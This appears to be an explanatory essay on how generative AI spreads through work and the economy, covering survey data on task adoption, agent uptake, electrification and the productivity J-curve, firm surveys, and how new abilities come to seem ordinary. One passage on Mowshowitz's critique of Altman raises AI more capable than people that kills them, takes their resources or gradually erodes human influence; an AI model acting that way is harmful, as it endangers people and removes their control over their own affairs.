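The Bass model counts people as adopters from the day they start using a tool and ignores how much they later do with it. The economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey measure which tasks people use AI for in their Equitable Growth paper, which covers four rounds of the survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked roughly 14,000 workers for their job titles and looked up the ten most important tasks for each occupation in O*NET, an American government database. Workers then marked which of the ten they did, and which of those they regularly did using generative AI. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. The method leaves out any work outside an occupation's top ten tasks.

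Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six had rates above 70%. The highest rate for any task was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. An occupation can have a higher rate than any of its tasks because workers use AI for different parts of the job. If 40% of workers used AI for each of four tasks, and the choices were independent, 87% would use it for at least one.

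People who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others. The task itself explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a person uses AI for it. Adding education, race, sex and age raises this to about 13%, but accounting for differences between individuals raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others doing the same tasks hardly use it.

The economists suggest that learning accounts for part of this difference. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task when

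gain from AI > cost specific to the task + cost specific to the worker + other costs

Workers need less effort to adopt an AI tool for a new task once they have experience with it. Suppose someone needs ten hours to learn to use a chatbot well, and it would then save them fifteen hours a year on reports and four on emails. The time saved on reports would exceed the learning time within a year, while the time saved on emails alone would not. But after learning to use the chatbot for reports, the worker can use it for emails with almost no further effort.

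Three tests support this account. In the first, current users who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than those who had not, or about 9% of the average number of tasks that workers do. But people who are keen on AI tend to start earlier and would probably use it for more tasks anyway.

To get around that problem, the economists calculated how often *other* workers used AI for the tasks in each person's job. People whose jobs include tasks often done with AI have more reason to learn to use it, however keen they were to begin with. On this measure, a 10-point increase in a person's AI use for their other tasks goes with a 5.4 to 7.0 point increase in the chance that they use it for a given task. Using the same method, the economists found that using AI at work raised the chance of using it at home by about 50 points, with a wide margin of error.

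Both calculations assume that keen people do not end up in jobs with more AI-friendly tasks. To make this more plausible, the economists compare people within broad occupational groups, but a technically minded person may still choose the more technical job within a group. Comparing people within narrow occupations left too little variation for the method to work well. The evidence favours the learning account, but it is still unclear how much of the difference between workers that account explains.

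If learning matters a great deal, people should use AI more as they gain experience. But average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work have been flat since November 2024, when comparable figures begin. Light use by newcomers could be offsetting an increase among more experienced users.

Appel and colleagues found clearer signs of deeper use in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in late 2024 and early 2025 to 39% in August 2025. Users may have learned to delegate, or the model may have become good enough to complete tasks correctly on the first try.

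### Where fast uptake stops

Few people use generative AI for physical or personal work. Only 5.3% of animal caretakers, 10.4% of licensed practical nurses and 11.3% of housekeeping cleaners use it for their jobs. Nobody in the survey reported using it to drive a truck, collect specimens from patients or prepare a treatment area. Some of these figures may rest on as few as 20 answers, and zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate above 10%. Small samples may also explain the surprisingly high figure of 60.7% for construction equipment operators.

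Concerns about liability and privacy seem to limit the use of AI in some office work it could help with. The economists predicted adoption using an earlier study's scores of how much language models could speed up each task. They predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and 51.8% of bank tellers would use AI, but only 16.8% and 18.1% did. AI use was also well below the prediction for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance. This work involves confidential records or mistakes with serious consequences, though the economists infer these reasons and did not ask workers about them. Clerical workers may also have weaker computer skills or less to gain from working faster. Among chief executives, who can largely decide how they work, AI use was 27 percentage points above the prediction.

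Rules don't stop everybody, and managers often can't see who is using a chatbot. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how likely they were to use AI under different rules, 52.5% said they were likely or extremely likely to use it if unrestricted use was allowed, 42.2% if there was no explicit policy, and 13.4% if it was banned.

These answers concern imagined classes, and students may have understated what they would do. Employees could behave differently because they risk their jobs, but they also have deadlines to meet and colleagues to keep up with. Surveys may undercount unapproved use at work, since people who hide it from their employer may also hide it from an interviewer. The risk to the employer also depends on what people paste into the chatbot, because a single confidential file can do more damage than many harmless questions.

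AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or editing files, lack several advantages that helped chatbots spread. Briefly's *The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun* quotes a journalist saying that tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex typically cost money and can be intimidating to set up. The journalist runs Claude Code in the terminal, a text window traditionally used by programmers. Setup may be becoming less of an obstacle, since Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that non-developers had become the fastest-growing group of Codex users by June, although software remained its main use.

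Consumer agents require less technical knowledge, yet few people use them for errands. Osmonbekov reports that agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. DoorDash's chief executive spoke of "maybe several hundred orders" since agents began placing them. Meta's agent Muse gained 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks of its September launch, according to Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*. Many people therefore had an agent but still ordered their own rides. Muse started quickly, though it is still far behind chatbots.

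Uber's chief executive's explanation is that ordering a ride takes a median of 50 seconds, so an agent can save little time. This fits Contractor and Reyes' idea about scattered tools, since one app already does the whole job. Airbnb's chief executive argues that people enjoy choosing where to stay and want to do it with their companions. All three companies are developing their own AI features and have reason to play down outside agents, and their figures cover only the first couple of months. But using an agent also requires more trust than using a chatbot, because a bad booking costs money, while a bad answer usually just means asking another question.

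Most people find AI "only modestly useful, a more clever Google search", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Using a chatbot this way teaches people to ask questions, but does little to prepare them to give a program access to their files and credit card.

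## Why organisations and economies change more slowly

An employee can start using a chatbot during a lunch break, but the employer needs much longer to change how it handles claims, checks work or trains new staff. Narayanan and Kapoor base the normal-technology view largely on this difference. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that invention, product development and adoption each have their own speed limit, so removing one would leave the others in place.

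### Limits on invention, products and adoption

Invention matters least to the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and harms come mainly from use. They also say that AI researchers tend to focus on popular ideas, and once neglected neural networks for decades, and that more papers don't guarantee more progress. They cite Chu and Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more.

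Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers can give a system harder work only once it has done easier work safely. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten. An experienced clerk may know which supplier's invoices need a second look, but a model can't learn this from documents if nobody has written it down. Developers therefore have to learn from how their products are used in each industry, and perhaps in each organisation for complex work, while privacy concerns discourage firms from sharing their data. Narayanan and Kapoor add that social media feeds run on general machine-learning models yet still need roughly a million lines of other code. That example, from early 2025, is dated because AI agents can now write much of this code, but unwritten knowledge remains a harder problem.

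Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables. They argue that a major reason is safety, because testers can't anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

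The main example is a tool from Epic, a company that makes hospital records software. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That made sepsis easy to "predict" in old records, but patients who had not yet been diagnosed had no such prescription, so the tool lost a strong clue in the cases where doctors needed a warning.

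Regulators enforce some of this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. But Epic's tool reached hospitals with its flaw undetected, so the case is stronger evidence that hospitals should move slowly than that they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to expect AI's economic effects to take decades. When AI makes a service cheap, its price falls and people move to work that AI can't yet do. That remaining work always includes the most valuable work, so AI would not take over a large part of the economy all at once.

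### How factories adopted electric power

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in Manhattan in the early 1880s, and the first electric motors were soon driving factory machines. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found that nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first central generating station opened before electricity clearly affected productivity statistics.

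In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept much of this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The building and the order of work stayed the same, and the gains were small.

Larger gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, place this change mainly in the 1920s. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.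 Total factor productivity, the ratio of output to the labour and capital used to produce it, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to existing factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. More expensive labour, which had little to do with electricity, contributed to the surge as well. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers more reason to use labour efficiently when electrification was giving them a better way to do it.

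This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the delay, but it also shows that rapid change can follow one. At those growth rates, manufacturing became over 60% more productive in ten years, after gaining at most about 35% in the previous thirty. The main cause of the delay also applies less to AI. A firm that adopts AI may have to replace old software, contracts and job descriptions, but seldom a building. The wait should therefore be shorter than 40 years, though a single case from a century ago can't show by how much.

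### The productivity J-curve

When a firm reorganises office work around AI, its accounts show little of what it has built. Most of the investment needed alongside the tools is staff time spent on retraining, redesigning procedures and tidying data. Official statistics count that time as an input but leave out most of what it produces, so measured productivity suffers at first. Later, the new procedures help produce things that the statistics do count, and measured productivity overstates the improvement. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) names this pattern after its shape, a dip followed by a longer climb.

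Suppose an insurer has ten clerks who each handle 100 claims a month. For a while, two of them stop handling claims so they can write down the office's procedures and test an AI system on old cases. Once the system works, the two return to claims, and the ten clerks get through more than they did before.

| | Clerks handling claims | Clerks building the system | Claims per month | Measured output per clerk |
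|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| During the work | 8 | 2 | 800 | 80 |
| Afterwards | 10 | 0 | 1,100 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then jumps by 37.5%. If the accounts had counted the system the two clerks built as output worth the 200 claims they gave up, productivity would have stayed at 100. The 100 extra claims would then count as the return on that investment. If the system only earns back its cost before it needs replacing, the insurer's efficiency has not changed, and the whole J-curve comes from how productivity is measured. If the system is worth more than it cost, there is also a real gain.

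For the economy as a whole, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error. With one kind of capital, their formula comes to

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (i − k)

Both growth rates refer to total factor productivity. The multiplier m is total investment, visible and hidden, per dollar of visible investment, and s is visible investment as a share of output. Visible investment grows at rate i, and the capital stock grows at rate k. If each dollar spent on computers comes with two dollars of hidden work, m is 3. With s at 1%, i at 30% and k at 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the capital stock still grows by 10%, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. The error disappears once the two rates are equal, even if hidden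 investment continues.

Nobody can observe m directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from how much more stock market investors pay for a company than its visible assets are worth. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), estimates that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, after adjusting for hidden investment in computer hardware and software. High share prices can also reflect market power or excessive optimism, so the true adjustment may be smaller.

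In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether hidden AI investment could explain that decade's slow growth. American output was growing about 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly than before the 2008 recession, a shortfall of $107 billion in 2017. Companies' visible spending on AI was $26 billion to $39 billion, so each dollar of it would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to account for the shortfall. The researchers considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller.

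The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. One would expect them both in the early years of a technology that will eventually pay off and when firms are spending money on one that never will. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that the current evidence fits both the start of a J-curve and integration that is simply slow.

### What firms and official statistics report so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only an hour and a half. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had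 not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee.

The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, while cutting employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. Yotzov and colleagues also asked American employees, who expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. A productivity gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, which would help where productivity has barely grown but is far from a transformation.

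Another survey from the same months reported larger gains. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers at American firms, how much AI investment had raised labour productivity. They reported an average gain of 1.8% for 2025 and expected 3.0% for 2026. If 89% of these firms had seen no effect, as in the four-country survey, the other 11% would have needed average gains of about 16% to produce the 2025 average.

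Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as productivity. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity gains using the executives' own estimates of how AI had changed revenue and employment, they got only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% elsewhere. They think revenue lags behind real improvements. The executives may also overestimate how much AI helps, as METR's programmers did. The two surveys agree on jobs, since the financial executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

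For most firms, light use explains the missing gains better than the J-curve does, because they have invested little in AI. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 on it in 2026, which is about $300 per employee at a firm of median size. Small firms spend mostly on running costs such as software subscriptions. Staff time would add to this, but a firm that has bought some subscriptions and changed little else doesn't have a large hidden investment that could pay off later. A J-curve is more likely at the largest firms, which build their own tools.

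Official productivity figures have been good recently, though they don't separate out AI's contribution. American productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, though. Growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which implies an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters.

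Data from the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, hint more strongly that AI is raising productivity. The sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the whole economy's, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). If AI is raising productivity, one would expect to see it there first. But technology companies also cut staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and that alone would raise output per worker.

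Studies of AI's effect on jobs find different results for newcomers than for workers as a whole. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) summarises several of them. Humlum and Vestergaard, using Danish administrative records, found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. By August 2026, the data company Revelio Labs put that gap at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages.

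These findings can all be true. A firm that needs less labour may first stop hiring beginners while keeping its current staff, whose hours and pay then hardly change. Total employment in an industry would change later still. Esposito and Zhang looked for such a change across 72 American industries and found none by early 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT had lost slightly more jobs in industries more exposed to language models, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

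### A sudden gain and a slow one

Esposito and Zhang also built a model of how an economy absorbs an improvement in AI. Both work at micro1, which recruits people to help train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on work, though Esposito and Zhang publish the model's equations and assumptions.

In the model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing, checking and correcting together cost less than a person. If a person costs $30 for a task and AI needs $30 of computing and $6 of checking, the firm keeps the person. If AI becomes 50% more efficient, computing costs $20, the total falls from $36 to $26, and the firm switches to AI. Esposito and Zhang simulate this efficiency gain together with a 25% fall in the effort needed to start a new project, and compare three versions.

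| Efficiency gain | Sales of existing products | Largest fall in hired hours | Time until hours recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Adjust at once | 0.07% | About 4 years |
| Sudden | Adjust slowly | 4.6% | About 3 years |
| Spread over seven years | Adjust slowly | 0.23% | About 7 years |

The technology is the same in the first two rows. The large fall comes from assuming that firms can't quickly sell more of their existing products. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours to make 100 units, and AI reduces that to 95 hours. If it still sells 100 units, five hours of paid work disappear. If it can cut its price and sell 105 units, it needs almost 100 hours again. In the model's slow version, firms take about three and a half years to close half the gap between what they sell and what they would now like to sell. A sudden productivity gain therefore cuts hours long before sales can catch up, but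 sales have time to grow if the same gain arrives over seven years.

If the gain spreads over two years and sales adjust slowly, hours fall by 1.1% to 1.9%. If it spreads over five years or more, no version produces a fall of more than 1%. Whether hours eventually end up above or below where they started depends on a separate assumption about how much less people choose to work when their incomes rise.

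Esposito and Zhang chose the seven-year pace to match adoption so far, so their model can't show that AI will spread that slowly. It also includes only one improvement, of 50%, whereas AI models keep improving. And because it treats all households as one, it can't show young workers losing while others gain. The model is more useful for interpreting payroll figures. Those up to early 2026 rule out a sudden gain of the size in the model, but a dip of 0.23% is too small to see in them, so they can't be used to tell a slow effect on jobs from no effect.

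### Could AI shorten the delay?

People who expect faster change reply that earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, could not install themselves, but an AI agent may be able to study a firm's files, rewrite its old software and train its staff. In the version of this argument that Sarma and colleagues describe, highly capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. On this view, AI is less like electricity, which took decades to become useful, than like an able new employee, who needs weeks or months.

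How much this would help depends on which part of the work causes the delay. A project at a bank might take 24 months, with 12 spent on technical work, 6 on legal and security reviews, and 6 on training staff and agreeing new responsibilities. If AI did the technical work ten times as fast, the project would still take a little over 13 months, and even instant technical work would only halve the total. To save much more time, AI would have to shorten the reviews and negotiations too, and managers and regulators would have to allow it. An AI agent might also learn much of an experienced clerk's unwritten knowledge by following meetings and messages for a year, but only if the firm gave it access.

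Sometimes no integration is necessary. A publisher that buys illustrations can switch from an artist to an image generator the same day, because the picture arrives finished and nothing else in the firm has to change. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that copywriters and translators have lost substantial numbers of jobs. Both sell text that customers can easily get elsewhere. The delay they describe gives much more protection to people who work closely with colleagues than to people who deliver a finished item.

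New firms offer another way to avoid the delay, because a company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies which found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries that were more exposed to AI, or where it was more useful to founders. In the computing era, American firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers by 1998. This supports the argument, but the change took twenty years, and new firms would have replaced many old ones even without computers. There is also no sign yet that newly opened workplaces are creating more jobs in the industries most exposed to AI. In some fields, new firms face the same constraints as old ones, since a new bank needs a licence and a new hospital has to protect its patients.

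Firms may also wait until AI is good enough and then adopt it all at once. Uptake can "be swift and feel sudden" after a technology reaches a certain quality, according to *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Small improvements in an agent's reliability at each step of a task could lead to this. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. A firm might reasonably reject the first agent and buy the third.

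Across the economy, such jumps would partly average out, because a travel booking needs less reliability than a payroll run or a drug prescription. Adoption would be abrupt only if many tasks crossed their thresholds together, as they might after a large improvement in a general model. Of these replies, this one seems to describe the most likely route to a visible surge within a few years, since it doesn't require AI to overcome legal or political obstacles. But it applies best to work that firms can hand over entirely to AI. Where AI changes how people work together, firms would still have to reorganise, even with a better model.

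### Evidence that would decide

Sarma and colleagues doubt that current figures can settle the matter, because both sides can explain them. People who expect AI to integrate itself can say that today's systems are not yet capable enough to test their claim.

The most direct evidence for one side or the other would be how long a firm takes to change a process after deciding to use AI for it. If AI can do its own integration, this time should fall with each generation of models, and fall most at firms that let agents do the installing. If it stays at two or three years while the models improve greatly, the organisational limits are real. Hospitals and banks would be the hardest test, because reviews take up so much of the time there.

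Comparing young and old firms in the same industry would show whether newcomers escape the delay. If they do, they should have higher output per worker and a quickly growing share of sales, not just be more numerous. To test the J-curve, researchers would need to record how much staff time firms spend on retraining and redesign. If the J-curve holds, firms that invested heavily should first fall behind similar firms and then overtake them. If they fall behind and stay there, the investment has failed. Any effect on jobs should appear in the hiring of beginners in exposed occupations years before it appears in total payrolls.

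The executives in the four-country survey also forecast that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% by about the end of 2028. A gain several times as large would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects take decades. If nine in ten again report no effect, that would suggest that executives, too, underestimate how long reorganisation takes.

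## How new AI abilities come to seem ordinary

Normalisation is the process by which people stop noticing a new ability and come to expect it. By the time a firm has reorganised its work around an AI tool, most of its staff may have stopped noticing the tool. This is one reason why nobody might remember a turning point, even if the change was fast.

A manager might start using AI to write the minutes of meetings. The first set surprises her, and she shows it to colleagues. A month later, she switches the tool on at the start of every meeting without thinking about it. By the end of the year she no longer takes notes, so when the tool fails she has no record of what people agreed. Around the same time, she starts to complain that it confuses two colleagues with similar voices, though a year earlier she would not have expected software to write minutes at all.

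Many workers do not yet use AI routinely. In 2026, Gallup found that 52% of American workers used AI in their role, but only 30% used it a few times a week or more and 15% used it daily. Users mostly wrote and edited with it (51%) or looked things up (49%). To measure how much people depend on AI, and not just how often they use it, researchers would have to see what happens to their work when the tool is unavailable.

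### Four ways to stop noticing

People can *adapt to a new level*, so that an ability stops making them feel better off. At first the manager enjoys the half-hour she saves after each meeting, but other work soon fills it.

The *baseline for comparison* can also change. In that case the manager still benefits, but she compares this month's minutes with last month's and forgets the notes she used to write by hand. Reminding her of those notes should bring back some of the surprise, but it would have much less effect if she no longer benefited.

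People who compare AI only with its recent past can miss how much it has improved over a longer period. Sarma and colleagues report METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR measured length by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. Somebody who always compared the current agent with one from a year earlier would see roughly a 3.3-fold increase each time, and might conclude that nothing unusual was happening. Over five years, the same trend produces about a 380-fold increase.

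People may also redefine intelligence to exclude whatever machines have learned to do, a habit researchers call the "AI effect". Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* attributes a short version of the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." For instance, once a program could beat strong chess players, many people decided chess was just calculation.

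*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a related experiment by two Stanford researchers, Santoro and Monin. They listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour or feeling love. About 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. In a later experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

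But people did not downgrade the traits they share with AI, although the researchers had predicted they would. They saw logic as just as central to being human as before. The experiments therefore support only part of the older idea, and they concern what makes people human, not what counts as intelligence. Participants also answered soon after reading a text, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people will eventually get used to news of AI advances.

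Redefinition isn't always defensive. People once had good reason to think a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well, and chess programs proved them wrong. A new standard is more suspicious if people adopt it only after a machine has met the old one. In *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, a programmer tries to avoid this by applying the standards he thinks he would have set in 2018: reasoning, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to attempt most human tasks. He judges that the newest models clearly meet the first three and arguably the fourth. Several commenters disagree, one because the models could not yet work alone for long or keep learning from experience. He reconstructed these standards eight years later, so hindsight may have shaped them.

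Finally, a tool can *disappear into other products*. Few people think of AI when a filter removes junk mail or face recognition unlocks their phone, though both rely on techniques from AI research. The drawback is that people can't question a decision if they don't know software made it.

In a 1992 essay, *Information and communication technologies and the moral economy of the household*, Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out what became known as domestication theory, a sociological account of how a device becomes part of a household. It has four elements. In *appropriation*, a household acquires the device. In *objectification*, its members find a place for it, such as the corner of the living room where the television stands. In *incorporation*, they fit it into their daily routines. In *conversion*, they use it in dealings with the outside world, for example by talking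 about last night's programme at work.

On this account, making a technology ordinary takes families a good deal of work and argument. With a chatbot, parents have to decide whether a child may use it for homework and whether its answer settles a dispute at dinner. Families can decide differently, or reject the tool. The theory fits AI less well in two respects. A chatbot takes up no space in the living room, so families have little to decide about where to put it. It also changes after people have settled on rules for it. A family that allowed a chatbot because it could only explain fractions may find, after an update, that it completes the whole worksheet.

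### "The Gentle Singularity" and its critics

The best-known statement of normalisation for AI is in Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. "Singularity" means the point at which AI progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman thinks people will live through it without much drama. They were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph or a small program, and soon wondered when it would write a novel or create a company. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the minimum that everyone expects).

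He also argues that exponential progress always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. This is true of any exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's gain is always twice last year's, so there is no particular point where the curve turns upwards.

Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and thinks AI might allow a decade of research in a year or even a month. He still claims that this will "feel impressive but manageable", and his main evidence is how the years from 2020 to 2025 felt. But most people could choose whether to use AI during those years, so their calm is weak evidence of how somebody would feel after losing a job to it.

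In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people have found ways to ignore AI rather than got used to it. They are busy, he says, so they take the easiest gains and don't notice how much more the tools could do. Even Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a living, had not found time to work out everything OpenAI's latest model could do for him. He suspects the same ignorance explains why there had been so few AI scams and so little productivity growth. If he is right, AI could still shock people, because they have not yet absorbed even the abilities it already has.

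Mowshowitz accepts that people get used to strange things very quickly. He disagrees with Altman more deeply about what happens once AI is more capable than people. Nobody can adapt to something that kills them or takes away the resources they need to live, and a worker can't adapt by competing with a system that does every job better. He also mentions a gradual loss of human influence, which could progress far without any one day seeming alarming. How people adjusted to past tools is weak evidence about these outcomes, because those tools still needed people to use them.

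Critics also argue that the essay serves Altman's interests. James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". He reads the essay as a well-timed answer to bad polling and to warnings of mass unemployment from Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic. Pethokoukis writes that Altman makes radical change "feel digestible" by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental. Mowshowitz reads the essay more bluntly, as Altman saying that everything will be fine, so he shouldn't be regulated.

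The charge is a good reason to distrust the essay's reassurance, since the head of an AI company gains if the public stays calm. But it doesn't refute the observation that people get used to new abilities, which Mowshowitz shares even though he has no such stake. Pethokoukis himself is sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. The weak step in the essay is inferring that people will be all right from the observation that they stop being amazed.

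### How people stop remarking on the weather

Researchers have measured normalisation more carefully for weather than for AI. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted tweets about the weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. They allowed for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

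People posted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. But where the same week of the year had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more when it was cold again. This suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with most weight on two to four years earlier. Humid heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

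People might have stopped commenting because they had learned to cope, or only because they had come to expect such weather. To find out which, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made people's language more negative, and this effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the temperatures but still felt worse because of them. Scoring mood by counting words is crude, and Twitter users differ from the general public, but the study measured mood and comments about the weather in the same population over the same weeks.

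The researchers then applied the moving baseline to climate projections for a future with very high emissions. In these projections, the United States becomes much hotter over this century than it was in 1981–2010, yet about a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal compared with what people would be used to by then.

This is only an analogy for AI. People take up AI because they find it useful, which isn't true of the weather, and their baseline for software that changes every few months may move much faster than their baseline for the seasons. The study is more useful for its method, which measured how much people talked about a change separately from how much the change affected them. Few studies of AI have measured both.

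### Used to AI, or barely affected by it?

A simpler explanation for calm about AI is that it has changed little for most people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Of the workers surveyed, 55% did not use AI for work even once a month. Another 12% used it but did not report saving as much as an hour a week. The remaining third reported saving at least an hour. Only 9% of workers reported saving eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the time saved.

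Even AI users often describe fairly narrow changes. According to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users in Gallup's November report said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees say it has improved their productivity, but only 16% call the effect extremely positive, and Gallup concludes that AI has rarely transformed their work. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly reports more benefit to individual tasks than to the way workplaces run.

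The gains also go disproportionately to people who were already doing well. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs to begin with. Altman writes that "most of us" are used to AI, but he may be generalizing from the people he knows.

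Normalisation makes these survey answers harder to interpret. To say whether AI has changed their work, people have to remember what that work was like before, and getting used to AI would distort that memory. Someone who has forgotten how tiring it was to write reports from scratch may sincerely say that mental effort hasn't changed, which is the same answer they would give if it really hadn't.

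It is also unclear whether people are calm about AI. Gallup found that 18% of American employees think AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job within five years, and the figure is 23% among those whose employer has adopted AI. This worry has grown as adoption has spread. Pethokoukis cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. People can find a chatbot unremarkable and still fear what AI will do to them, so general attitudes to AI are a poor measure of whether the tools have become ordinary.

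Better evidence would separate three explanations for why somebody says little about AI.

| Explanation | Talk about AI over time | Effect on the person's work | Response to a demonstration of current tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has got used to AI | Rises, then falls | Large and lasting | Little surprise |
| AI has little to offer the person | Low, or falls after a brief trial | Small | Perhaps surprise, but no change in use |
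| The person is ignoring what AI can do | Low, or falls after a brief trial | Small | Surprise, followed by heavier use |

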